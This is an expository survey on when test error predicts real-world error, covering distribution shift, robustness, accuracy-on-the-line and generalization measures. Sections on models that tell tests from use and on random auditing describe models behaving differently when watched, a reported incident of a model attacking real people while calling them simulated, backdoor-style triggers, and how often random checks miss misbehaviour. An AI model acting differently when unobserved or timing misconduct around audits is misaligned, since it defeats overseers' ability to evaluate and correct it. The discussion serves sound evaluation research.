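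Carefully repeating the process used to collect a test set doesn't guarantee that the new data will have nearly the same distribution. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. If a change in the image distribution caused the whole drop, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions must have been at least about 0.11.

Even perfect knowledge of the inputs would not reveal a change in how they are labeled. For example, a company might start treating newsletters as spam without any change in the e-mails it receives. Only labels from after the change would show this. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives a version of the additive bound with one term for the distance between the input distributions and another for the difference between the labeling rules.

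Theorists have replaced total variation with measures that consider only the kinds of mistakes a given class of classifiers can make. The resulting bounds are less pessimistic, but they usually include the error of the best single classifier for both distributions together, which nobody can measure without labels from deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the labelling rule stays the same and the input distributions are close by such a measure, yet the best classifier for the old distribution fails completely on the new one. The survey also reports that, without any sample from the new distribution, no algorithm restricted to a fixed class can guarantee to learn a good classifier for it, even if no input is more than twice as common there as in the old distribution. The multiplicative bound still applies to a classifier that has already been tested,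 but knowing that W is at most 2 requires evidence from outside the test.

### Systems that can tell a test from use

Like an ordinary spam filter, a language model gives the same answer to the same input whether or not the input is part of a test, apart from random variation. But test inputs may contain clues that real requests lack, and a model can respond to those clues. If the clues are reliable, the distance between the distributions of test inputs and real requests is close to 1, and a larger test of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it detects a test.

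In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score was the probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. If these transcripts were representative, a score of 0.89 would mean that the total variation distance between test and real transcripts was at least 0.53. For a classifier with a 1% error rate in testing, the additive inequality would then give an upper bound of at least 54% on the error rate in use.

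A model that can detect a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models do. They note that the bias could be in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has detected that a simulated action will have no consequences.

Both possibilities complicate the UK AI Security Institute's report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The institute investigated an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test while stating that they were simulated. It then ran 100 simulated scenarios on eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they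 were in a test of their alignment, so the institute could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and a narrow confidence interval around each rate wouldn't resolve that uncertainty.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports a similar pattern. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% when it didn't. If the suspicion itself caused that difference, and the model suspected a test in half of its episodes, the benchmark would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5%, while the rate in use, without that suspicion, would be 39%. But the scenes that raise suspicion may also be easier to handle safely. Suspicion also didn't always stop the model. In one episode it guessed that it was in a test, considered refusing and went ahead anyway.

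Experiments that change a model's beliefs about being tested are better evidence of cause and effect, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which steering test awareness changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing stated suspicions had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

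Developers could measure how test awareness affects their own models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found internal signs that test awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of that influence, which readers would need to correct the test results.

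### Auditing randomly chosen predictions

An operator can avoid having to compare test data with deployment data by drawing the test sample from the deployment data. Suppose a classifier makes a million predictions in a month, and each prediction, once made, has a 1% chance of being randomly selected for an auditor to check. If the auditor finds 100 mistakes in 10,000 checks, the error rate over all the month's predictions is at most about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

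The randomness comes from the operator's draw, so the data don't have to be random. Inputs can come in clusters, drift during the month, come from an attacker or differ completely from the training data, and the limit still holds for that month's predictions. It holds even if the system can recognise ordinary tests, provided that it can't tell in advance which predictions the auditor will check.

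This method is ordinary validation and needs no new mathematics. The operator splits the predictions at random into a checked set and an unchecked set, then uses the usual theorem to bound the error on the unchecked set. The bound requires the checked predictions to be representative of the unchecked ones. A mismatch with the training data may make the classifier worse, but it doesn't invalidate the bound.

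A more ambitious version lets the auditor judge the system's answer and justification instead of working out the right answer independently. This could extend auditing to questions that people can't easily answer themselves, but it assumes that an answer that convinces the auditor is right. If auditors accept one in five wrong answers, the 1.2% limit becomes 1.5%. When a system produces persuasive mistakes, nobody may know what share of them auditors accept.

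A deeper objection is that deployment data are never i.i.d., because later inputs can always contain some sign that time has passed. For example, a system might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that no one has publicly factored it. Tests run before the factors are known would not contain this trigger. Random audits don't prevent the change in behaviour, but they can detect it if they continue after the trigger appears. Audits of past predictions still provide no guarantee about future ones.

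Audits also cannot undo the harm that happens before they detect a problem. If auditors check 1% of predictions, the first failure they catch will be, on average, the system's 100th, and there is a 5% chance that they will miss the first 298. These numbers don't depend on how rare failures are. Collecting the 3 million clean checks needed to certify a failure rate of one in a million would take 300 million predictions, and a system with that failure rate would fail about 300 times over that many predictions.

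An operator may accept three hundred misfiled e-mails but probably not three hundred unauthorised bank transfers. The operator could hold each selected transfer until an auditor approves it, but this would stop only about 1% of the bad ones. Random checks may deter a system that needs to misbehave many times to achieve anything, because an auditor will probably notice. They deter much less if a single success is enough, because the system has a 99% chance of avoiding the check. For actions that could do irreversible damage, the operator has to check every one before it takes effect or limit what the system can do.

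## Whether a small gap between training and test error shows resistance to input changes

A classifier can have a small generalization gap and still make many errors. Random guessing, for example, has about the same high error rate on training and test data. A classifier that labels every scan healthy also has almost no gap, and no change to a scan can alter its answer, but it is useless for diagnosis. If a network makes no training mistakes, its estimated gap equals its test error, so the gap provides no additional information.

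A small gap and a low test error together don't limit the error on altered inputs. Suppose a network classifies CIFAR-10 images perfectly, and a programmer adds a rule that makes it answer wrongly whenever the 3,072 numbers describing an image add up to a multiple of 10,000. About one image in 10,000 has such a total in both the training set and the test set, so both error rates rise to about 0.01% and the gap stays near zero. But an attacker who may change each number by up to 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, can bring any image's total to a multiple of 10,000 and so make the network misclassify it.

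Robust error is the probability that a classifier gets a new example, or some permitted alteration of it, wrong. When each number in the example may change by at most 8, this network has a true error of 0.01% and a robust error of 100%.

### From robustness to a small gap

A theorem does connect robustness with the gap, but it starts from robustness. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled examples into K cells before seeing any data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the classifier's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other possible example in the same cell. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

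|true error − training error| ≤ ε + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

If every cell contained exactly its expected share of the n training examples, training and test error could differ by at most ε, because the classifier would do about as well on new examples as on the training examples in the same cells. The square-root term accounts for random variation in how many examples land in each cell. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this variation for any one group of cells, and a union bound over all 2^K groups produces the term with K.

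For a classifier whose decision boundary is at least a distance γ from every training example, cells no wider than γ give ε = 0. The classifier that labels every scan healthy needs only two cells, one for each label. With 50,000 examples, the theorem correctly limits its gap between training and test error to 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, even though the classifier is useless.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of values in each input grows. Suppose each value is between 0 and 1, there are two labels, and each cell is a box with sides of 0.1 paired with one label. With three values per input there are 2,000 cells, and 50,000 examples give a margin of 24 points. With four values there are 20,000 cells and the margin is 74 points, which makes the bound worse than guessing. CIFAR-10 images would need 10^3,072 boxes.

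Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust", but weak robustness does not imply resistance to input changes. It requires only that, as n grows, the average loss on a whole new sample not noticeably exceed the training loss, except on a share of samples that shrinks to zero. A sample in which an attacker has altered every image can belong to that excluded share, so the network with the faulty totals counts as weakly robust. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) likewise notes that a model that generalizes well may not come from a robust algorithm.

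Reducing the dependence on K remained an open problem for about a decade. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced K with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training example. K itself survives only inside a logarithm. With L = ln(2K/δ), their margin for ordinary error rates is

ε + (1 + √2)√(TL/n) + 2TL/n.

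This can be an enormous improvement. If a million examples with 20 numbers each occupy only 100 boxes, the margin apart from ε is 18 points, while the old formula gives more than a billion points. The improvement isn't enough for images, though. Even if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fell into a single box, the margin would still be 119 points because the formula includes the logarithm of 10^3,072.

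Kawaguchi and colleagues found that T was far smaller than K on every real dataset they tried. But T can never exceed the number of training examples, so with cells this fine it had to be far smaller than K. They also tried coarser cells, made by projecting each image onto three random combinations of its pixels. K then fell to 100 and T was below 30. With 60,000 examples and T = 30, the new margin is 16 points, compared with 4.9 for the old one. Coarse cells also group very different images together, which can make ε as large as 1. The experiments compare only K and T, because ε is the same in both bounds.

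### Sensitivity to small random changes

Experiments support a link better than these bounds do. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on image datasets, varying their size, optimizer and other settings. They measured sensitivity by the Jacobian norm, which describes how much a network's class probabilities change when its input changes slightly. For tiny random noise, the average squared change in these probabilities is the variance of the noise times the square of this norm.

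On every dataset, networks with a lower average norm on test images tended to have smaller gaps. Changes that worsened generalization, such as training on random labels or leaving out data augmentation, also raised the norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) similarly reports that methods that improve generalization reduce input sensitivity.

So for networks like these, a small gap is some evidence of resistance to small random noise. But nearly all of Novak and colleagues' networks had 100% training accuracy, so their gaps equaled their test errors. The study therefore can't show that the gap adds any evidence of resistance beyond the test error.

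Random noise is also much milder than a deliberate attack. If a network responds to only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change, a random step typically moves its output about 55 times less than a step of the same length in that direction. Novak and colleagues explicitly distinguish their average-case measure from work on attacks. Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones, as expected when a network is almost certain of the wrong label.

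### Accurate networks that fail under attack

An adversarial attack alters an input slightly to make a classifier err. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports tests on a large image network that classified 97.88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its test error was therefore 2.12%, so its test error exceeded its training error by at most 2.12 points. The mildest attack reduced its accuracy to 52%, and the strongest attacks reduced it to zero.

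Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into two parts. In the first, the classifier is wrong about the original input. In the second, it is right about the original input, but some permitted change alters its answer. Test error estimates only the first part.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) distinguishes changes that produce another plausible image from those that don't. Robustness to the first kind was clearly related to generalization, which makes sense because the data distribution can produce such images and true error counts mistakes on them. Ordinary adversarial examples fell outside the set of plausible images, so true error doesn't count mistakes on them. In this study, training on more data improved generalization without reducing robustness to these examples,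 so the two goals need not conflict, but achieving one doesn't ensure the other.

### Why robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the difference can come from the data rather than from a flawed training method. In its model, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and one centre is the negative of the other.

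For example, let each input have 10,000 numbers. In one class every number averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, in the other class the signs are reversed, and each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes a single training example and uses its numbers, multiplied by the label of +1 or −1, as the weights of a linear classifier. A positive score means a right answer:

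1. A new example scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier typically errs on about one new example in 20,000.
2. An attacker shifts each number by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, in the direction that hurts most. The 10,000 small shifts add up and lower the score by about 20,300, so nearly every new example gets the wrong label.
3. The training example itself scores about 260,000, because the weights contain its own noise. The same attack can't change its label.

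The gap between training and test error is about 0.005 percentage points for ordinary error and nearly 100 points for robust error. Averaging 25 training examples cancels enough noise in the weights to make the robust error practically zero.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this need for data in their model. For inputs of d numbers and a fixed attack size, robust learning takes roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, any method has a robust error close to 50%, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

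The number of extra examples needed to learn a classifier that resists input changes depends on the kind of data. If every number in the original input is −1 or +1, a classifier can undo small changes by rounding, and then it needs no more examples than for ordinary learning. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and networks trained on them reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test data.

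CIFAR-10 was much harder. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, which searches for a harmful alteration of each training image and fits the network to the altered version. The network's robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images was at most about 13 points.

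### Overfitting to attacks

Longer training rarely hurts test performance in ordinary deep learning. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that it often hurts performance under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published network raised its robust test error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

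Stopping training early recovered most of the loss. It also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. The basic method, stopped at its best point, had 42.3% robust error, compared with 43.4% for a newer algorithm whose reported result had relied on early stopping. Choosing the stopping point by test results is adaptive reuse of the test set, but it made little difference here. In a run with a smaller network, choosing the stopping point with 1,000 held-out validation images gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point on the test set.

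Rice and colleagues found only one addition that clearly improved on early stopping. They added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and reached 40.2%. This fits the result of Zhai and colleagues, who point out that one can check whether an alteration changes a network's answer without knowing the right label.

Later work has relied heavily on artificial images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8. The best ordinary network was 99.5% accurate on unaltered images. Someone choosing by test error would prefer that network to the most robust one, and would also prefer the network with 97.88% accuracy that failed completely under strong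 attacks.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of robust networks, describes a network with 74% robust accuracy, trained on 300 million generated images using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to such networks levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), competitive networks on RobustBench still depend on adversarial training.

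*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can also raise or lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a network can fit its altered training images almost perfectly and still have low robust error if the data are good enough, the classes are well separated and the attack is small. They also conclude that some gap in robust error is inevitable.

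A tester can measure robust error directly and bound it the same way as ordinary test error. For a network fixed beforehand, 2,472 failures on 10,000 attacked images give an exact upper limit of 25.4% at 95% confidence. This limit covers only the attack used, and a stronger attack may find mistakes that this one missed. Ruling out mistakes under every permitted change requires a certified radius for each input, which is a distance within which the network's prediction provably stays the same.

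### Errors in noise and the nearest mistake

Accurate networks misclassify some images that are very close to ordinary ones, which surprised many researchers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that these errors are about as close as one should expect from the networks' error rates on noisy images.

Take an image that a linear classifier gets right, and add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers. The classifier's boundary is flat, so only the part of the noise pointing straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image has. If the noise causes a mistake with probability μ, the distance from the original image to the boundary must be

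distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. But the noise acts on all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, which puts a typical noisy version at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause a mistake with a change about 24 times smaller than noise that causes one only 1% of the time.

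As the error rate on noisy versions of an image falls, the distance from the image to the nearest misclassified input grows very slowly. The distance is 0.48 when one noisy version in a million is misclassified, and 0.60 when one in a billion is. Cutting the error rate ten-million-fold, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, means an attacker has to change the image only about 2.6 times as much.

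Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest mistakes that an attack could find. The distances were close for most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted a mistake at a distance of 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246 and the attack found a mistake at 0.189.

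They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise causes mistakes with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the median noisy image farther from a mistake than a flat one does. However, the theorem applies to noisy images. For the original image, the argument relies on the boundary's observed resemblance to a flat one. A network trained adversarially on handwritten digits was an exception, becoming more robust to small attacks but no more accurate on noisy images.

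Neither the gap nor the test error on unaltered images appears in the formula. A network that errs on 1% of noisy versions of its training images and 1% of noisy versions of its test images has no gap between training and test error under noise, but it still misclassifies some images close to the originals. To detect these mistakes, a tester has to measure the error rate on noisy test images. In one of Ford and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on noisy images was 99.9% accurate on its training images and 77.5% accurate on test images with the same noise. An ordinary network was 95% accurate on unaltered test images.

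A stronger claim would be that if a classifier makes any errors on unaltered images, most images must lie close to one that it gets wrong. This holds for "concentrated" distributions, in which nearly all points lie close to any set with, for example, 1% probability. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) notes that it isn't clear whether real images have such a distribution, and develops a method to measure this on datasets.

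Noise tests also expose some false defences. Ford and colleagues examined several published methods that had seemed robust only because they prevented the usual attacks from finding mistakes, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate.

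## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels only by the background, labeling photographs with grass "cow" and those with sand "camel". The background matches the animal in 95% of photographs in both the training set and the test set, so training error and test error are both 5%. With 500 mistakes on 10,000 test photographs, the exact 95% upper limit on the true error is 5.4%. If a zoo then uses the classifier in enclosures where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, the error rises to 50% because the background no longer helps identify the animal.

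The 5.4% limit remains valid because it applied only to photographs like those in the test. The additive inequality for distribution shift also holds, but the two distributions are at least 45 points apart, so it could not guarantee an error below 50%.

A larger test wouldn't have helped. Suppose a second classifier relies on the animal's appearance and errs on 6% of photographs from any source. A developer who chooses by test error will pick the first classifier, and testing on more photographs from the same source will only make the developer surer of that choice.

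*SpurAudio* (2026) measures a similar failure in classifiers that learn to recognise sounds from one or five labelled examples per class. Their accuracy fell when the background of a new clip matched the background of examples from a different class, and it fell further when this happened more often. Classifiers sometimes rely on the background even when the task is easy without it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trace this reliance to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a misleading cue creates in the training data.

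### Accuracy on the line

The cow example shows what can happen, but not how often. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from its training distribution (familiar accuracy) and on examples from a different distribution (shifted accuracy). They then converted both accuracies to numbers of standard deviations with the function Φ⁻¹ and plotted one against the other.

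On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in converted accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same categories | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
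| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data changed its accuracy on both the original CIFAR-10 test set and the rebuilt one, but the same line still related the two accuracies. Developers who had worked only on accuracy on familiar data had therefore been improving accuracy on shifted data as well.

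The line generally lies below equality, so accuracy under shift is predictable but lower than accuracy on familiar data. There are clear exceptions. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumour in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The pattern also broke down when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, where the line fit with an R² of only 0.44.

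### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line has to appear. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w, scaled to length one, has a familiar accuracy of Φ(w·μ/σ). The shift changes the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise to γσ. Substituting these values gives

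Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + β(w·Δ)/(γσ).

If the classifier is chosen independently of Δ, then w·Δ is typically about 1/√d, which is small when the dimension d is large. Ignoring this term leaves a line with slope α/γ. At a slope of 0.7, accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data become about 82%, 88% and 95% on shifted data.

The argument assumes that the shift has no particular relation to what the classifier learned. In the zoo, the shift removes the signal that one classifier uses but not the signal that the other uses, so their order reverses. Attackers also violate this assumption, since they choose Δ after looking at w. The model also explains the poor linear fit under random noise, because a linear relationship requires that the noise change only in size and keep the same shape across directions. When Miller and colleagues gave the added noise the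 same pattern of correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Finding the slope ordinarily requires labelled examples from the new distribution, which could be used to bound the new error directly. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an alternative from Baek and colleagues. When accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. But when the networks rely on a misleading cue, the agreement rates lie above the accuracies, so the forecast is too optimistic. Two networks that both judge by the background would agree on every photograph in the zoo and be wrong about half of them.

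*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for forecasting accuracy under shift and found the same weakness. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups came from a strong misleading correlation, which is where a developer most needs a warning. On subgroups without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

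In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two reasons that classifiers can fail under shift. One is that the best possible test score sometimes requires using a misleading cue. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The marks carried information in the test data, but they wouldn't be there when the network made the diagnosis itself.

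In other cases, a classifier that ignores the cue would score just as well, but neither training nor testing favours it. If the background and the animal indicated the same label in every training photograph, a classifier could fit the data perfectly using any mixture of the two, and training would produce one of these mixtures more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and compared them on "stress tests" aimed at particular weaknesses. Networks with equivalent scores on ordinary test data behaved differently on the stress tests in all the applications they studied, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. Harder data alone would not explain these differences, because it should have made all the networks worse together.

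A developer may be able to fix the problem without losing any accuracy on familiar data, but has to know what to test for.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that accuracy on shifted data does not typically rise in a line with accuracy on familiar data. They fine-tuned over 31,000 pretrained image networks and compared the two accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. Some pairs did produce a rising line. In others, networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracies on shifted data. In a third group, networks did badly on the shifted data however well they did on familiar data, and a fourth group showed no clear trend.

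Even so, error on familiar data was the best single predictor of error under shift among the measurements they could make on one dataset, ahead of calibration and resistance to attacks. They never saw higher accuracy on familiar data go systematically with lower accuracy under shift, and they still recommend maximising accuracy on familiar data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find such reversals in several datasets. They warn that studies that select models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the models that do best under shift. This may partly explain the disagreement, because Wenzel and colleagues used an initial sweep to choose four training settings that included the best performers. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reversal can arise when some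 training labels are wrong. Fitting those labels leads a model to give weight to irrelevant features, which may do little harm until those features change.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift rise together on many popular benchmarks because the shifts in those benchmarks don't make relying on misleading cues hurt accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that even when a benchmark includes examples where such cues do hurt, averaging over all examples can hide that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on those examples.

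Suppose 80% of the shifted photographs have ordinary backgrounds and 20% have misleading ones. One network classifies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A second network, which is more accurate on familiar data, gets 96% and 30% right, for an overall accuracy of 82.8%. The second network has higher accuracy on the shifted photographs overall, even though it does worse on those with misleading backgrounds.

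That paper's method, OODSelect, searches for such groups, and those it found had recognisable content. A search like this could just pick out hard examples, so the researchers separated out the ones misclassified most often, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*. The search needs labels for the shifted examples, so it can diagnose a failure but can't predict one on unlabelled data.

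A developer might instead run one shifted test and hope that it predicts accuracy on others. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets was the best predictor of shifted accuracy they tried, and that combining it with familiar accuracy predicted considerably better than familiar accuracy alone. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging evidence from language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They tested two families of models on several shifted datasets throughout fine-tuning. After they controlled for familiar performance, the correlation between two shifted tests could be positive or negative, depending on the model.

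### Looking for a warning sign in the network

Another approach is to look for a warning sign in the trained network. Many candidates, such as the size of the weights, come from error bounds computed from training data. A bound of 900% certifies nothing, but the worse of two networks could still have the higher bound.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 such measures on more than 10,000 networks, at first without any shift. Their main set had 2,187 networks, one for every combination of three values of seven settings, including depth, learning rate and batch size. They scored each measure on how well it ranked pairs of networks by generalization gap, taking the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

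Scoring all pairs of networks together can give a poor measure too high a score. A measure based only on a network's depth would score 0.362, because deeper and shallower networks had different gaps. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over the settings, which lowered that measure's score to 0.11.

The best measures on this stricter score were based on sharpness, which is high if small changes to the weights cause many training mistakes. One version scored 0.516, which corresponds to putting about 76% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, the true gaps with random errors of about two percentage points added would score 0.487. A bound based on the spectral norms of the layers, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, scored −0.434, meaning it put most pairs in the wrong order.

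A measure that does well on average can still fail completely on particular kinds of change. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of training runs. They grouped the pairs by the exact change between the two runs, such as going from three layers to four with everything else fixed, and looked at each measure's worst group. Every measure had at least one group in which it was wrong every time. Most measures did well when the amount of training data changed. Changes in width and depth were much harder, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked across a large share of the groups.

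Judging a measure by its worst group is fair when the measure is part of a theory meant to explain why networks generalize. For a practical tool the standard is harsh, since a measure that is right in 99 groups out of 100 would fail. But to rely on such a measure, a developer would need to know in advance which group it gets wrong.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that some measures change greatly with choices that barely affect the test error. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. The path norm started at around 100,000 with one standard optimizer and was near 0.1 with another. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. A bound based on how likely random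 weights are to fit the training data did follow the difficulty of the data, but it doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it can't show how a change in training affects generalization.

All these tests used familiar data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with corrupted or perturbed CIFAR-10 test images. They used each measure to choose one network from a pool without looking at the altered images. The table shows each measure's regret, averaged over 26 pools. Regret is 0 if the chosen network had the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images, and 1 if it had the largest.

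| How the network was chosen | Mean regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Accuracy on held-out unaltered images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Calibration error on training data | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 |
| At random | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Loss on held-out unaltered images | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

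Sharpness and input sensitivity were the most reliable measures. Both clearly beat a random choice, but the experiment doesn't establish that they beat ordinary held-out accuracy, because their intervals overlap with its interval. Reliability also depended on what differed between the networks. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance when only the learning rate changed, and several did much better when only the penalty on large weights changed.

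Judging networks by their gap instead of their accuracy should matter little, because the main comparison kept only networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only three convolutional networks and artificial alterations. Wenzel and colleagues found that performance on artificially corrupted images behaved much like accuracy on familiar data and reflected little of what is specific to real shifts.

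The zoo could not have foreseen the problem from any measure of this kind, because such measures are computed from the network and its training data, which are the same whether the next photographs come from the old source or from the new enclosures. A tester can find out that the classifier relies on the background by pasting cows onto sand, but only after thinking to check the background.

### The dispute about advanced AI

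The linear relationship also comes up in debates about whether advanced AI systems will do something unintended once they have more power than they had in training. Some people who doubt this cite Miller and colleagues as evidence that performance in training predicts performance on quite different data.

The experiments compared accuracy under shift with held-out accuracy, not training accuracy. One objection to the argument is that training accuracy would predict less well, because it can't detect overfitting. Over 95% of Jiang and colleagues' networks had a training accuracy above 99%, yet their generalization gaps varied widely, which supports the objection. A defender of the argument can answer that this hardly matters, because developers can always hold out some of their data at random.

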